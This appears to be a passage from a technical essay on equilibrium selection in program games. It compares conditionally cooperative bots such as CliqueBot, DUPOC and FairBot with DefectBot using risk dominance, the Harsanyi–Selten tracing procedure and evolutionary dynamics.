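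Van Damme's stag hunt example shows that payoff uncertainty and Harsanyi and Selten's theory can select different equilibria when there are more than two players. Hunting stag gives a payoff of 1 if everyone does it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare gives x for certain. With two hunters, both approaches select stag when x is below 1/2. With three, small payoff uncertainty leads to stag only when x is below 1/3, while Harsanyi and Selten's general definition, which uses the tracing procedure, selects stag up to about 0.38.

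### Conditional cooperation at no cost

The thresholds in the comparisons below are original arithmetic from the payoff matrix and do not come from the literature. Each comparison lets both players choose between DefectBot and one conditionally cooperative program. With CliqueBot, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 submits CliqueBot | Player 2 submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
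| **Player 1 submits DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

DUPOC and PrudentBot produce the same matrix. A player who unilaterally deviates from mutual cooperation loses 2, and a player who unilaterally deviates from mutual defection loses nothing. The products of the two players' losses are 4 for cooperation and 0 for defection, so cooperation risk-dominates.

Harsanyi and Selten's definition does not cover this game, because mutual defection is not a strict equilibrium. But the case for cooperation is stronger here than in the games the definition does cover, because CliqueBot weakly dominates DefectBot, meaning it never earns less and sometimes earns more. CliqueBot is the better choice if there is any chance that the other player has submitted it, and a player who is certain to face DefectBot is indifferent between the two.

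Uncertainty about the payoffs of the base game would not change this. CliqueBot and DefectBot both defect against DefectBot, so they earn the same against it whatever the payoff for mutual defection is. The global-games argument cannot eliminate DefectBot either, because it eliminates only strictly dominated strategies and DefectBot is not one.

### Paying to read the other program

Comparing texts or searching for proofs takes time and computing power. Suppose we subtract c from a player's payoff for submitting CliqueBot or DUPOC, whatever the other player submits, and subtract nothing for submitting DefectBot, which reads nothing.

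| | Player 2 submits CliqueBot | Player 2 submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits CliqueBot** | 2 − c, 2 − c | −c, 0 |
| **Player 1 submits DefectBot** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

A player who unilaterally deviates from mutual cooperation now loses 2 − c, and one who unilaterally deviates from mutual defection loses c. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as c is no more than 2, but it risk-dominates mutual defection only if c is below 1. A 50–50 belief about which program the other player has submitted gives the same threshold, since CliqueBot then yields 1 − c on average and DefectBot yields 0. More generally, a player should accept the loss of c from reading if the probability that the other has submitted CliqueBot is above c/2. This threshold is 25 per cent at c = 0.5 and 75 per cent at c = 1.5.

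When c is between 1 and 2, the two criteria conflict, as in Aumann's stag hunt. Payoff dominance favours CliqueBot, because both players would earn 2 − c instead of 0, and risk dominance favours DefectBot. But Aumann's objection to promises still doesn't apply, because a player who submits DefectBot earns 0 whatever the other submits. So Harsanyi's reason for relying on risk dominance alone is weaker here than in the stag hunt.

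The players' costs may differ, for example because one has cheaper computing. If the costs are c₁ and c₂, cooperation risk-dominates when (2 − c₁)(2 − c₂) > c₁c₂, which simplifies to c₁ + c₂ < 2. Suppose c₁ is 0.2 and c₂ is 1.5. Player 2 would choose DefectBot if it held a 50–50 belief about player 1's choice, but cooperation still risk-dominates because the left-hand product is 0.9 and the right-hand product is 0.3. The argument for cooperation here is that player 2 should be more than 50 per cent confident that player 1 will cooperate, since player 1 has little to lose by reading.

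Morris and Shin's investment game has the same structure as the game with equal costs. Doubling the investment game's payoffs and setting θ = 1 − c/2 gives the matrix above, and the investment cutoff of θ = 1/2 becomes c = 1. Players who are slightly unsure of a common reading cost would therefore choose CliqueBot when their estimate of it is below 1 and DefectBot when it is above 1.

But half of that argument requires that c might be negative, so that some players would submit CliqueBot even if they were certain to face DefectBot. c could be negative if reading the other program taught players something valuable. If everyone knows that c is never negative, submitting DefectBot at every estimated cost remains an equilibrium. The half that starts from costs above 2 still works, so payoff uncertainty rules out cooperation at costs above 1 but doesn't guarantee it at costs below 1.

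Risk aversion can also change which equilibrium is risk-dominant if the payoffs are amounts of money. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, give an example in which two players earn 16 each if both choose *a* and 8 each if both choose *b*. If they choose differently, the one who chose *a* gets 0 and the other gets 7. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose *a* or *b*, choosing *a* yields 8 on average and choosing *b* yields 7.5, so the equilibrium in which both choose *a* is risk-dominant. If each player's utility is instead the square root of the money they receive, the average utilities are 2 for *a* and about 2.74 for *b*, so the equilibrium in which both choose *b* is risk-dominant.

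Pease and Whitmeyer call one action safer than another if greater risk aversion never shrinks the set of beliefs for which it is preferred. By this test, DefectBot is safer than CliqueBot with a reading cost, because its certain payoff of 0 lies between CliqueBot's possible payoffs of −c and 2 − c. Risk aversion can therefore lower the threshold of c = 1 but cannot raise it. The threshold falls to 2/3 for players who weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. No such correction is needed if payoffs already include attitudes to risk, as game theorists often define them.

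### Cooperating with a small probability

The ε-grounded FairBot risks being exploited instead of paying a fixed cost. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε.

| | Player 2 submits ε-grounded FairBot | Player 2 submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits ε-grounded FairBot** | 2, 2 | −ε, 3ε |
| **Player 1 submits DefectBot** | 3ε, −ε | 0, 0 |

A player who unilaterally leaves mutual cooperation gets 3ε instead of 2, a loss of 2 − 3ε. A player who unilaterally leaves mutual defection loses ε. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium up to ε = 2/3, which matches Oesterheld's limit, but it risk-dominates only when the first loss is larger than the second, which requires ε below 1/2. Exploitability affects both losses, because a larger ε makes DefectBot more profitable against the FairBot and makes the FairBot lose more against DefectBot.

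The probability needed to justify submitting the FairBot is ε/(2 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1 this is 1/18, or less than 6 per cent, and at ε = 0.6 it is 75 per cent. Since the players choose ε, they can make cooperation almost as safe as it is with CliqueBot by choosing a small ε.

They may not want to make ε as small as possible, though, because a smaller ε means longer chains of simulations. Suppose each simulation reduces the payoff of the player whose program started the chain by k. On average, the FairBot starts a chain of (1 − ε)/ε simulations against its copy and 1 − ε against DefectBot. If the deviation losses include these reductions, cooperation risk-dominates when k is below 2ε(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε²). That limit is about 0.02 at ε = 0.01 and 0.16 at ε = 0.1. It peaks at about 0.27, when ε is also about 0.27, and falls to 0 at ε = 1/2. When k is large, a moderately exploitable FairBot can therefore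 be a safer choice than an almost unexploitable one.

### Whether transparency creates a stag hunt

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020) that most situations people describe as Prisoner's Dilemmas are closer to stag hunts. He gives four possible reasons: the players may meet repeatedly, have reputations to protect, be able to sign enforceable contracts, or know a good deal about how the others think. In the extreme case of the last, they can read each other's source code. Each of these conditions makes cooperation an equilibrium, but no player can bring it about alone.

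This is true of every program game in which conditional cooperation is an equilibrium. But Demski also assumes that only the bad equilibrium is safe. A player can guarantee a mediocre payoff by hunting rabbit, Demski's version of the hare, but can end up with less by aiming for the good equilibrium when others don't. Whether a program game has this property depends on the program.

| Cooperative choice and alternative | Loss from leaving cooperation alone | Loss from leaving the alternative alone | Probability needed to cooperate | Cooperation risk-dominates |
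|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag or hare (Aumann's payoffs) | 1 | 7 | 7/8 | No |
| CliqueBot or DefectBot, free reading | 2 | 0 | Any above 0 | Yes |
| CliqueBot or DefectBot, reading cost c | 2 − c | c | c/2 | If c < 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot or DefectBot | 2 − 3ε | ε | ε/(2 − 2ε) | If ε < 1/2 |

When reading the other program doesn't reduce a player's payoff, submitting CliqueBot is as safe as submitting DefectBot, and the game is closer to Hi-Lo than to a stag hunt. Demski makes a similar point about repeated games, where tit for tat does almost as well as possible against a player who always defects. He compares this to a stag hunt in which hunters can go after rabbits if the other hunter doesn't show up. CliqueBot gives a player the same option without lowering their payoff.

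Any positive reading cost or exploitability restores the risk, so Demski's description fits those games. But the risk is often much smaller than in Aumann's example. Payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict only when c is between 1 and 2 or ε is between 1/2 and 2/3. Outside those ranges, the difficulty of hunting stag is a poor guide to how hard it is to cooperate through programs. Demski also claims that players must often choose among several stags, but that concerns how they divide the gains and does not depend on risk.

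### How CooperateBot undercuts DUPOC

So far the players have had only two programs to choose from. Adding CooperateBot changes the effect of reading costs, because it gets mutual cooperation against DUPOC without paying to read anything. Garrabrant's *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* studies programs of this kind that pay to analyse each other, with a cost proportional to the number of layers of reasoning about proofs in a program. CooperateBot and DefectBot have none, DUPOC has one and PrudentBot has two.

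If each layer reduces a player's payoff by a small amount c, two DUPOCs are no longer an equilibrium, because either player can gain c by switching to CooperateBot. The best response to CooperateBot is DefectBot, which earns 3 with no deduction. The best response to PrudentBot is DUPOC, which cooperates with it and loses only c, half of what PrudentBot loses. Among these four programs, the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is for both to choose DefectBot.

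But Garrabrant found that there is also a cooperative equilibrium in which both players randomize over CooperateBot, DUPOC and PrudentBot. His payoffs for mutual defection and for cooperating alone are each 1 higher than the ones used here, but the same method works. Suppose the other player submits CooperateBot with probability x, PrudentBot with probability z and DUPOC otherwise.

- CooperateBot earns 2, except against PrudentBot, where it earns −1. Its average is 2 − 3z.
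- DUPOC cooperates with all three and earns 2 − c.
- PrudentBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against the others, and it pays for two layers. Its average is 2 + x − 2c.

The three programs have equal expected payoffs when x = c and z = c/3. At c = 0.1, each player submits CooperateBot 10 per cent of the time, PrudentBot about 3 per cent and DUPOC about 87 per cent. Each player's expected payoff is 1.9, the same as if both submitted DUPOC. DefectBot would earn 0.3 against this mixture, since it profits only from CooperateBot. The equilibrium exists until c reaches 1/2, where DefectBot earns as much as the other three programs.

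Garrabrant explains the result by who bears the burden of punishment. A player who submits CooperateBot relies on others to deter defectors, while one who submits DUPOC relies on others to deter CooperateBot. PrudentBot makes up for its extra burden by exploiting CooperateBot. Garrabrant also gives a proof that no other program defined by this kind of reasoning about proofs would do better against the mixture, but he calls his analysis a first draft that still needs careful checking.

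The mixed equilibrium is riskier than DUPOC alone because it includes some CooperateBots. A rough test is to treat the whole mixture as a single strategy and compare it with DefectBot. A player who leaves the cooperative equilibrium for DefectBot loses 2 − 4c, and a player who leaves mutual defection for the mixture loses 2c − 2c²/3. Cooperation then passes the 50–50 test only when c is below about 0.35, whereas the threshold is 1 when DUPOC and DefectBot are the only choices. Comparing equilibria properly with this many programs requires the tracing procedure.

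CliqueBot avoids the problem because a player who submits CooperateBot against it to save the reading cost faces defection and earns −1. Two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium up to c = 2, whatever other programs are available, because any program with a different text earns at most 0. Garrabrant's analysis does not cover CliqueBot, which compares texts instead of proving facts about behaviour. DUPOC cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate, including one that does no checking. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which also incur the reading cost. This brittleness led researchers to look for alternatives, but it also prevents free-riding on the reading cost.

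## The full Harsanyi–Selten procedure applied to eight programs

Comparing deviation losses works when two players have two strategies each, but players in a program game can usually choose among many programs. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory is meant to select one equilibrium in any finite game. It simplifies the game, lists candidate equilibria and compares them, first by payoff dominance and then by risk dominance. Its main tool is the tracing procedure, which starts from the players' initial beliefs about each other and moves step by step to an equilibrium. In the eight-program library of Duclaux and colleagues, tracing from equal initial probabilities leads to mutual cooperation. Which program the players use to cooperate depends on two outcomes that nobody has yet proved.

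### The steps of the theory

Van Damme derives the theory from three requirements. It must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, the recommended strategies must form an equilibrium, and the recommendation must depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. The last requirement rules out appeals to custom or to a program's name, and implies that a symmetric game has a symmetric solution.

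1. **Perturb the game.** Assume that a player who intends to use one strategy may use any of the available strategies by mistake, each with the same small probability δ. Solve this perturbed game, and then let δ shrink to zero.
2. **Decompose it.** Look for groups of players whose incentives don't depend on what anyone outside the group does, and solve their smaller games first. A program game between two players normally has no such groups.
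3. **Reduce it.** Remove inferior strategies. A strategy is inferior if some other strategy is a best response to all the same beliefs and to further beliefs as well. Then merge duplicates, which are strategies that always give the same payoffs, into a single strategy that uses each of them equally often. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. **List the candidates.** Find the smallest sets of strategies that contain every best response to beliefs about the set. Harsanyi and Selten call these primitive formations. Within each one, run the tracing procedure from a prior that gives every strategy the same probability. The equilibria it reaches are the candidates.
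5. **Compare the candidates.** Keep those that the others dominate least, giving payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Repeat until no more drop out.
6. **Break ties.** If several candidates remain, replace them with the equilibrium reached by tracing from an equal mixture of them. Compare it with the candidates that dropped out last.

When reading is free, the perturbation leads the theory to select CliqueBot over DefectBot. CliqueBot only weakly dominates DefectBot in the original game. In the perturbed game, a player who expects DefectBot must allow for a small chance of meeting CliqueBot, so CliqueBot is strictly better and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

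The priority of payoff dominance over risk dominance matters when the two conflict, as they do for CliqueBot and DefectBot when reading costs between 1 and 2. Both equilibria are then strict, so each is a primitive formation by itself and both become candidates. The 1988 theory selects mutual cooperation because it gives both players a higher payoff.

### How tracing works

The tracing procedure needs a prior, meaning the probabilities that each player initially assigns to the other's strategies. It then considers a series of games indexed by a number t, which rises from 0 to 1. If player 2 currently uses strategy s₂ and player 1's prior about player 2 is p₂, player 1's payoff from s₁ at stage t is

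(1 − t) × u₁(s₁, p₂) + t × u₁(s₁, s₂),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game. Player 2's payoff has the same form.

At t = 0, each player chooses a best response to the prior, which usually gives a single starting point. At t = 1, the prior has no weight and the players play the original game. The linear tracing procedure follows the equilibrium continuously from t = 0 to t = 1. Van Damme interprets t as the players' confidence in the solution they have reached so far.

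He illustrates the procedure with the stag hunt he used for payoff uncertainty, in which each player gets 4 if both hunt stag. If each gets 2 when both hunt hare, hunting stag is the best response when the other player hunts stag with a probability above 2/3. Suppose player 1 is initially certain that player 2 will hunt stag, while player 2 thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that player 1 will. At t = 0, player 1 hunts stag and player 2 hunts hare. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's current action, which draws player 1 towards hare and player 2 towards stag. By van Damme's formulas, player 1 switches to hare at t = 1/3, before player 2 would have switched to stag at t = 4/9, so both end up hunting hare. If player 2's initial belief is 60 per cent instead, player 2 switches first, at t = 1/6, and both end up hunting stag.

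If that belief is exactly 50 per cent, both players want to switch at t = 1/3. The path splits into branches that lead to all three equilibria of the stag hunt, including the one in mixed strategies, so the linear procedure gives no answer. Harsanyi and Selten designed the logarithmic tracing procedure for such cases. It adds the following term to each player's payoff:

η(1 − t)αᵢ × Σ ln sᵢ(a).

Here sᵢ(a) is the probability that player i uses strategy a, the sum runs over the player's strategies, αᵢ is a constant that reflects the size of the player's payoffs, and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so every strategy keeps some probability. This guarantees a single starting point even when strategies are tied. The procedure follows the path from there to t = 1 and then takes η to zero. In the ambiguous stag hunt, it ends at the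 mixed equilibrium, where each player hunts stag with probability 2/3.

Harsanyi and Selten claimed that this construction always works, but Schanuel and colleagues found in 1991 that the path need not be a simple curve and that its endpoints need not converge as η shrinks. They showed that the construction does work once a finite number of values of η are excluded. They also showed that the logarithmic and linear procedures agree whenever the linear one gives an answer, which it does for almost all priors.

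### The bicentric prior

Comparing two equilibria, A and B, for risk dominance requires a prior that represents uncertainty about which one the players will reach. Harsanyi and Selten construct this prior, called the bicentric prior, in three steps.

1. Player 2 assumes that player 1 expects A with some probability z and B with probability 1 − z, and chooses a best response to that expectation.
2. Player 2 does not know z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
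3. Player 2's prior probability that player 1 will use the strategy from A is therefore the share of values of z for which that strategy is the best response.

Player 1 forms a prior about player 2 in the same way. If the path from these priors ends at A or B, that equilibrium risk-dominates the other. If it ends at a third equilibrium, neither dominates.

The calculations in the rest of this section are original unless a source is named. In the first, each player chooses between DefectBot and an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 1/4. When the two programs meet, the FairBot earns −1/4 and DefectBot earns 3/4. Submitting the FairBot is justified if the opponent submits it with probability at least ε/(2 − 2ε) = 1/6. Five sixths of the possible values of z lie above that threshold, so the prior probability of the FairBot is 5/6.

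Against this prior, the FairBot earns 2 × 5/6 − 1/4 × 1/6 = 1.625, and DefectBot earns 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.625. Both players therefore start with the FairBot. At stage t the FairBot's lead over DefectBot is 1 + t/4, so neither player ever switches, and the path ends in mutual cooperation.

The same construction explains why cooperation could risk-dominate even though one player's reading cost was 1.5. When the other player's cost was 0.2, the thresholds for submitting CliqueBot were 10 per cent for the low-cost reader and 75 per cent for the high-cost reader. The bicentric prior gives the low-cost reader a 90 per cent chance of submitting CliqueBot, which is above the high-cost reader's threshold. It gives the high-cost reader a 25 per cent chance, which is above the low-cost reader's threshold. Both therefore start with CliqueBot and stay with it. In any two-player game with two strategies each,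 this happens exactly when the thresholds add up to less than 1, so tracing agrees with the comparison of deviation losses.

With three players, risk dominance can disagree with a 50–50 belief. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, give an example. Strategy A yields 4 if both other players also choose A and 0 otherwise. Strategy B yields 3 if both others choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If each of the others is equally likely to choose A or B, the expected payoff is 1 for A and 1.25 for B. The bicentric prior assumes that each player expects the other two to act alike. A is then the best response when z, the probability that they both choose A, is above 3/7, so each player initially gives each of the others a 4/7 chance of choosing A. Against that prior, the expected payoff is about 1.31 for A and 1.04 for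 B, so A is risk-dominant.

Werner Güth objected that beliefs of this kind reflect the strategic situation poorly, because a player who is unsure what two others will do need not expect them to do the same thing. He proposed treating the others' choices as independent. The change makes no difference in a two-player program game, since each player has only one opponent.

### Tracing a path through eight programs

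Duclaux and colleagues determined what happens when each of eight programs meets each of the others and itself. Five of the programs are new here or have had only a brief mention:

- TitForTatBot makes the move that its opponent makes against CooperateBot.
- OBot cooperates only with CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- EBot defects against CooperateBot, DefectBot and DBot, and cooperates with the rest.
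- CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

The descriptions of the first four programs summarize their moves within the library and are not their source code. The table shows the resulting payoffs to the player who submits each row's program. The last column is that player's average payoff when the other player is equally likely to submit any of the eight programs.

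| | Cooperate-Bot | Defect-Bot | TitForTat-Bot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | Cupod-Bot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 7/8 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6/8 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13/8 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11/8 |
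| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 7/8 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15/8 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 7/8 |

With a uniform prior, both players start with DUPOC, which has the highest average payoff. At stage t, if the other player is using DUPOC, a player earns 2t + (1 − t) × 15/8 from DUPOC and 2t + (1 − t) × 13/8 from TitForTatBot, the next-best program. DUPOC's payoff is higher by (1 − t)/4, so it remains a best response for every t, and the path ends with both players submitting it.

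The lead disappears at t = 1, where DUPOC, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot all earn 2 against DUPOC. They differ in how well they do against the rest of the library, which matters only because the prior gives those programs some weight. DefectBot is much further behind. It earns 0 against DUPOC and averages less against the prior than every program except DBot.

DUPOC's place at the top also depends on the outcome of its match with CupodBot, which Duclaux and colleagues were the first to prove. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CupodBot. The formal system in which the programs search for proofs treats the two moves alike, so making the same exchange in a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The two programs therefore make opposite moves when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates, and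 it earns 3. If both had defected, DUPOC's average would have been 12/8, and the path would have started with TitForTatBot instead.

### If two unproved outcomes go the other way

DUPOC's payoffs against DBot and EBot are less certain. Both cooperate with DUPOC, but only because a proof search fails. To prove that they cooperate, DUPOC would have to prove that the search fails, using a proof no longer than the search's own length limit. Whether such short proofs exist is an open problem in logic. If they don't, as assumed in the table, DUPOC defects and earns 3 against each program.

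Duclaux and colleagues repeat their analysis under the opposite assumption. DUPOC then finds the proofs, cooperates with DBot and EBot, and earns only 2 against each. Its average falls to 13/8, the same as TitForTatBot's. DBot and EBot earn 2 against DUPOC instead of −1, which raises their averages to 3/8 and 10/8. Both averages are still below OBot's 11/8.

The linear procedure no longer has a unique starting point, because every mixture of DUPOC and TitForTatBot is a best response to the prior. These two programs always cooperate with each other and with their copies, so the tie between them persists as t rises. Only OBot, which earns 3 against TitForTatBot, can disrupt it. If both players submit TitForTatBot for certain, they are in equilibrium only until t = 1/5, after which OBot would earn more. By t = 1, each player must submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/3 to deter a switch to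 OBot.

Every path from the tied starting points ends in mutual cooperation. Schanuel and colleagues showed that a continuous path always connects the logarithmic procedure's endpoint to an equilibrium at t = 0, so that procedure must end in mutual cooperation too. The players still earn 2 each, but tracing no longer singles out DUPOC.

### What this trace leaves out

Tracing from a uniform prior over the whole library is simpler than the full theory. It skips the perturbation and the removal of inferior programs, treats the eight programs as a single primitive formation, and never compares candidate equilibria.

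For the payoffs in the table, removing inferior programs is enough to select DUPOC:

1. DUPOC never earns less than TitForTatBot or CupodBot, and it sometimes earns more. The same is true of EBot compared with DBot. Remove TitForTatBot, CupodBot and DBot.
2. TitForTatBot was the only opponent against which OBot did better than DUPOC. Remove OBot.
3. OBot was the only opponent against which CooperateBot did better than DUPOC. Remove CooperateBot.
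4. CooperateBot was the only opponent against which DefectBot and EBot did better than DUPOC. Remove both, which leaves only DUPOC.

Because of the perturbation, a removed program can still be played by mistake. The argument still holds, because all eight programs are equally likely to be played by mistake and DUPOC has the highest average payoff against all eight. The theory therefore selects DUPOC before tracing any path or comparing any payoffs or risks. Mutual defection never becomes a candidate, so the disagreement over payoff dominance and risk dominance does not affect the result for this library.

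The elimination stops early if the two unproved outcomes go the other way. TitForTatBot then earns more than DUPOC against DBot and EBot, so it is no longer inferior, and only CupodBot and DBot are eliminated. With a uniform prior over the six remaining programs, DUPOC, TitForTatBot and OBot all average 4/3. Breaking this tie requires the perturbation and the logarithmic procedure, so the path from the eight-program prior is only a rough guide to the full solution.

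### Ties and cycles

The tie-breaking step can give an odd result. Suppose the players can submit only CliqueBot or DUPOC. Each program earns 2 against its copy and 0 against the other program, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates or risk-dominates the other. The theory replaces both with the equilibrium reached by tracing from an equal mixture of them. Both programs earn 1 against that mixture and remain tied at every later stage, so the path never leaves it. The theory therefore selects the mixed equilibrium that payoff dominance ruled out, in which each player expects only 1.

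The result follows from requiring the theory to depend only on the game's mathematical structure. Swapping the names of CliqueBot and DUPOC leaves the game unchanged, so such a theory cannot favour one over the other.

Adding a duplicate can break such a tie. When PrudentBot is added, it earns the same as DUPOC against all three programs, so the theory merges the two. But the theory perturbs the game before merging them and treats every program separately, so a mistake is twice as likely to result in a proof-based program as in CliqueBot. This gives the proof-based programs a slight advantage, however rare mistakes are. The solution becomes an equal mixture of DUPOC and PrudentBot, which always cooperate with each other, and each player's payoff rises from 1 to 2. Van Damme counts this sensitivity to duplicates among the theory's possible defects.

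Pairwise comparisons create a further difficulty when there are at least three equilibria. The bicentric prior depends on which two equilibria are being compared, so the results need not fit together into a ranking. Harsanyi and Selten's book contains an example of a cycle, in which A risk-dominates B, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. A simple one arises with these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

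| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both players choose the same strategy, they are in a strict equilibrium and earn 2 each. A player who deviates from the A equilibrium to B loses 2, while one who deviates from the B equilibrium to A loses 1. The products of the two players' losses are 4 and 1, so A risk-dominates B. C doesn't affect this comparison, because it always earns less than A against a player who chooses A or B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. All three equilibria give the same payoffs, so payoff dominance can't select one either. The procedure has to break the tie by tracing from an equal mixture of the three equilibria, and the players again end up randomizing, with an expected payoff of 1 each.

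The cycle depends on mismatched players earning different amounts. When reading is free and neither program can be exploited, mismatched players earn the same amount. The risk-dominant equilibrium is then the one where both players use the program that earns more against its own copy. This ranks unexploitable programs by a single number, so there can be no cycle among them.

Güth and Kalkofen proposed replacing risk dominance with a measure that cannot cycle. A player's resistance at equilibrium A against equilibrium B is the highest probability that the others switch to B at which the player would still rather stick with A. In the choice between DefectBot and the FairBot with ε = 1/4, each player's resistance is 5/6 at mutual cooperation and 1/6 at mutual defection. Their theory combines the players' resistances into an overall measure for comparing the equilibria. Van Damme considers the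 theory incomplete because the resistances can be combined in several ways, and the choice can change the solution.

In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) abandoned pairwise comparisons. He measured the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium would emerge, and selected the equilibrium with the highest probability. Since every equilibrium receives one number, the ranking cannot cycle, although it can have ties. In the three-strategy example, A, B and C must receive the same probability if the measure does not depend on their names.

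The 1995 theory also makes no payoff comparisons. When reading costs between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation therefore can't be selected simply because it gives both players higher payoffs, as it could under the 1988 theory.

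## The case for selection by evolution and learning

The theories so far are based on what two rational players would work out before choosing. Evolutionary game theory instead models a large population whose members copy programs that earn high payoffs, to find which programs would become common. The members don't have to predict each other's choices, so the circular reasoning of the stag hunt doesn't arise.

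When reading the other player's program does not lower a player's payoff, copying leads a population from defection to cooperation even if few members cooperate at first. When cooperating is risky, the outcome depends on where the population starts. In that case, rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run, but this holds reliably only when there are two programs to choose from. The arithmetic below is original where no source is named.

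### How a cooperative program spreads

The standard model is the replicator dynamics. Members of a large population meet at random in pairs, and each program's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. Suppose a share x of the population uses CliqueBot and the rest use DefectBot. CliqueBot meets a copy with probability x and earns 2x on average, DefectBot earns 0, and the population's average is 2x². The share of CliqueBot therefore changes at the rate

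x(2x − 2x²) = 2x²(1 − x).

This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so any positive share of CliqueBot eventually takes over. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but the population does not return to it once a few CliqueBots have entered.

The takeover starts slowly because a rare CliqueBot seldom meets a copy of itself. From a small share x, the takeover takes about 1/(2x) units of time. CliqueBot needs about 51 units to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, and about 502 units from 0.1 per cent. A program with a constant payoff advantage would need only slightly longer from the smaller share than from the larger one.

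With a reading cost of c, CliqueBot's share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2x − c), so it grows only if x is above c/2. At c = 0.5, CliqueBot dies out if it starts below 25 per cent. The ε-grounded FairBot's share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)[(2 − 2ε)x − ε], so it grows only if x is above ε/(2 − 2ε). A single uncertain player faced the same thresholds, but as probabilities instead of population shares.

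Copying alone does not select between two strict equilibria. Hofbauer points out in *Equilibrium Selection* that every strict equilibrium attracts nearby populations under every evolutionary dynamic. If all starting shares are equally likely, CliqueBot takes over with probability 1 − c/2. This probability is above one half exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the more likely outcome but not a certain one.

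### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson described in 1990 how a few cooperators could invade a population of defectors with a "secret handshake". The invaders display a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who displays it, and defect against everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, they earn 2 with each other and 0 against the rest, as CliqueBot does.

The handshake has a weakness because others can fake it. A mutant that displays the signal and defects anyway earns 3 from each signaller, while signallers earn only 2 from each other. Fakers therefore spread until cooperation disappears. In Aumann's stag hunt, by contrast, a faker who hunts hare earns 8 from a signaller, while signallers earn 9 from each other. A few fakers cannot spread in this game, so the handshake can move a population permanently from hare to stag.

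CliqueBot's signal is its entire text, which no program with different behaviour can copy. Duclaux and colleagues show why this matters more generally. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that makes any desired move but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have them, the program game's equilibria without randomization have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

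### Rare mistakes and the long run

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations whose members occasionally make mistakes. Avrachenkov and Singh (2015) summarize both models in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, everyone plays against everyone else and adopts the action with the higher average payoff. In Young's, players choose best responses to a sample of recent games. Mistakes can move either population out of any equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population spends a positive fraction of its time there even as mistakes become arbitrarily rare. In two-by-two coordination games, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

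*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) proves the result by counting mistakes. In its model, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and almost always chooses a best response. Here is the argument for 100 agents choosing between DefectBot and CliqueBot, which has a reading cost of 0.5.

1. If everyone uses DefectBot, switching to CliqueBot is a mistake until CliqueBot's share reaches the threshold of 25 per cent. Leaving defection therefore takes 25 mistakes, after which best responses can complete the change.
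2. If everyone uses CliqueBot, its share has to fall from 100 to 25 per cent, which takes 75 mistakes.
3. If each mistake has a small probability δ, the waiting times grow roughly like 1/δ²⁵ and 1/δ⁷⁵. As δ shrinks, the population spends almost all its time cooperating.

When reading the other program lowers an agent's payoff by 1.5, the two numbers are reversed and defection is stable. In general, the population settles on the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave, which in a symmetric two-by-two game is the risk-dominant one. When reading doesn't lower payoffs, the population can leave defection without any mistakes, because an agent surrounded by DefectBots earns 0 with either program and may pick CliqueBot. CliqueBot then becomes the better choice for the others.

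A population may take too long to reach the long-run equilibrium for that equilibrium to matter in practice. Even if one choice in a hundred is a mistake, the probability of 25 mistakes in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰, so a large population can remain in the wrong equilibrium for any practical length of time.

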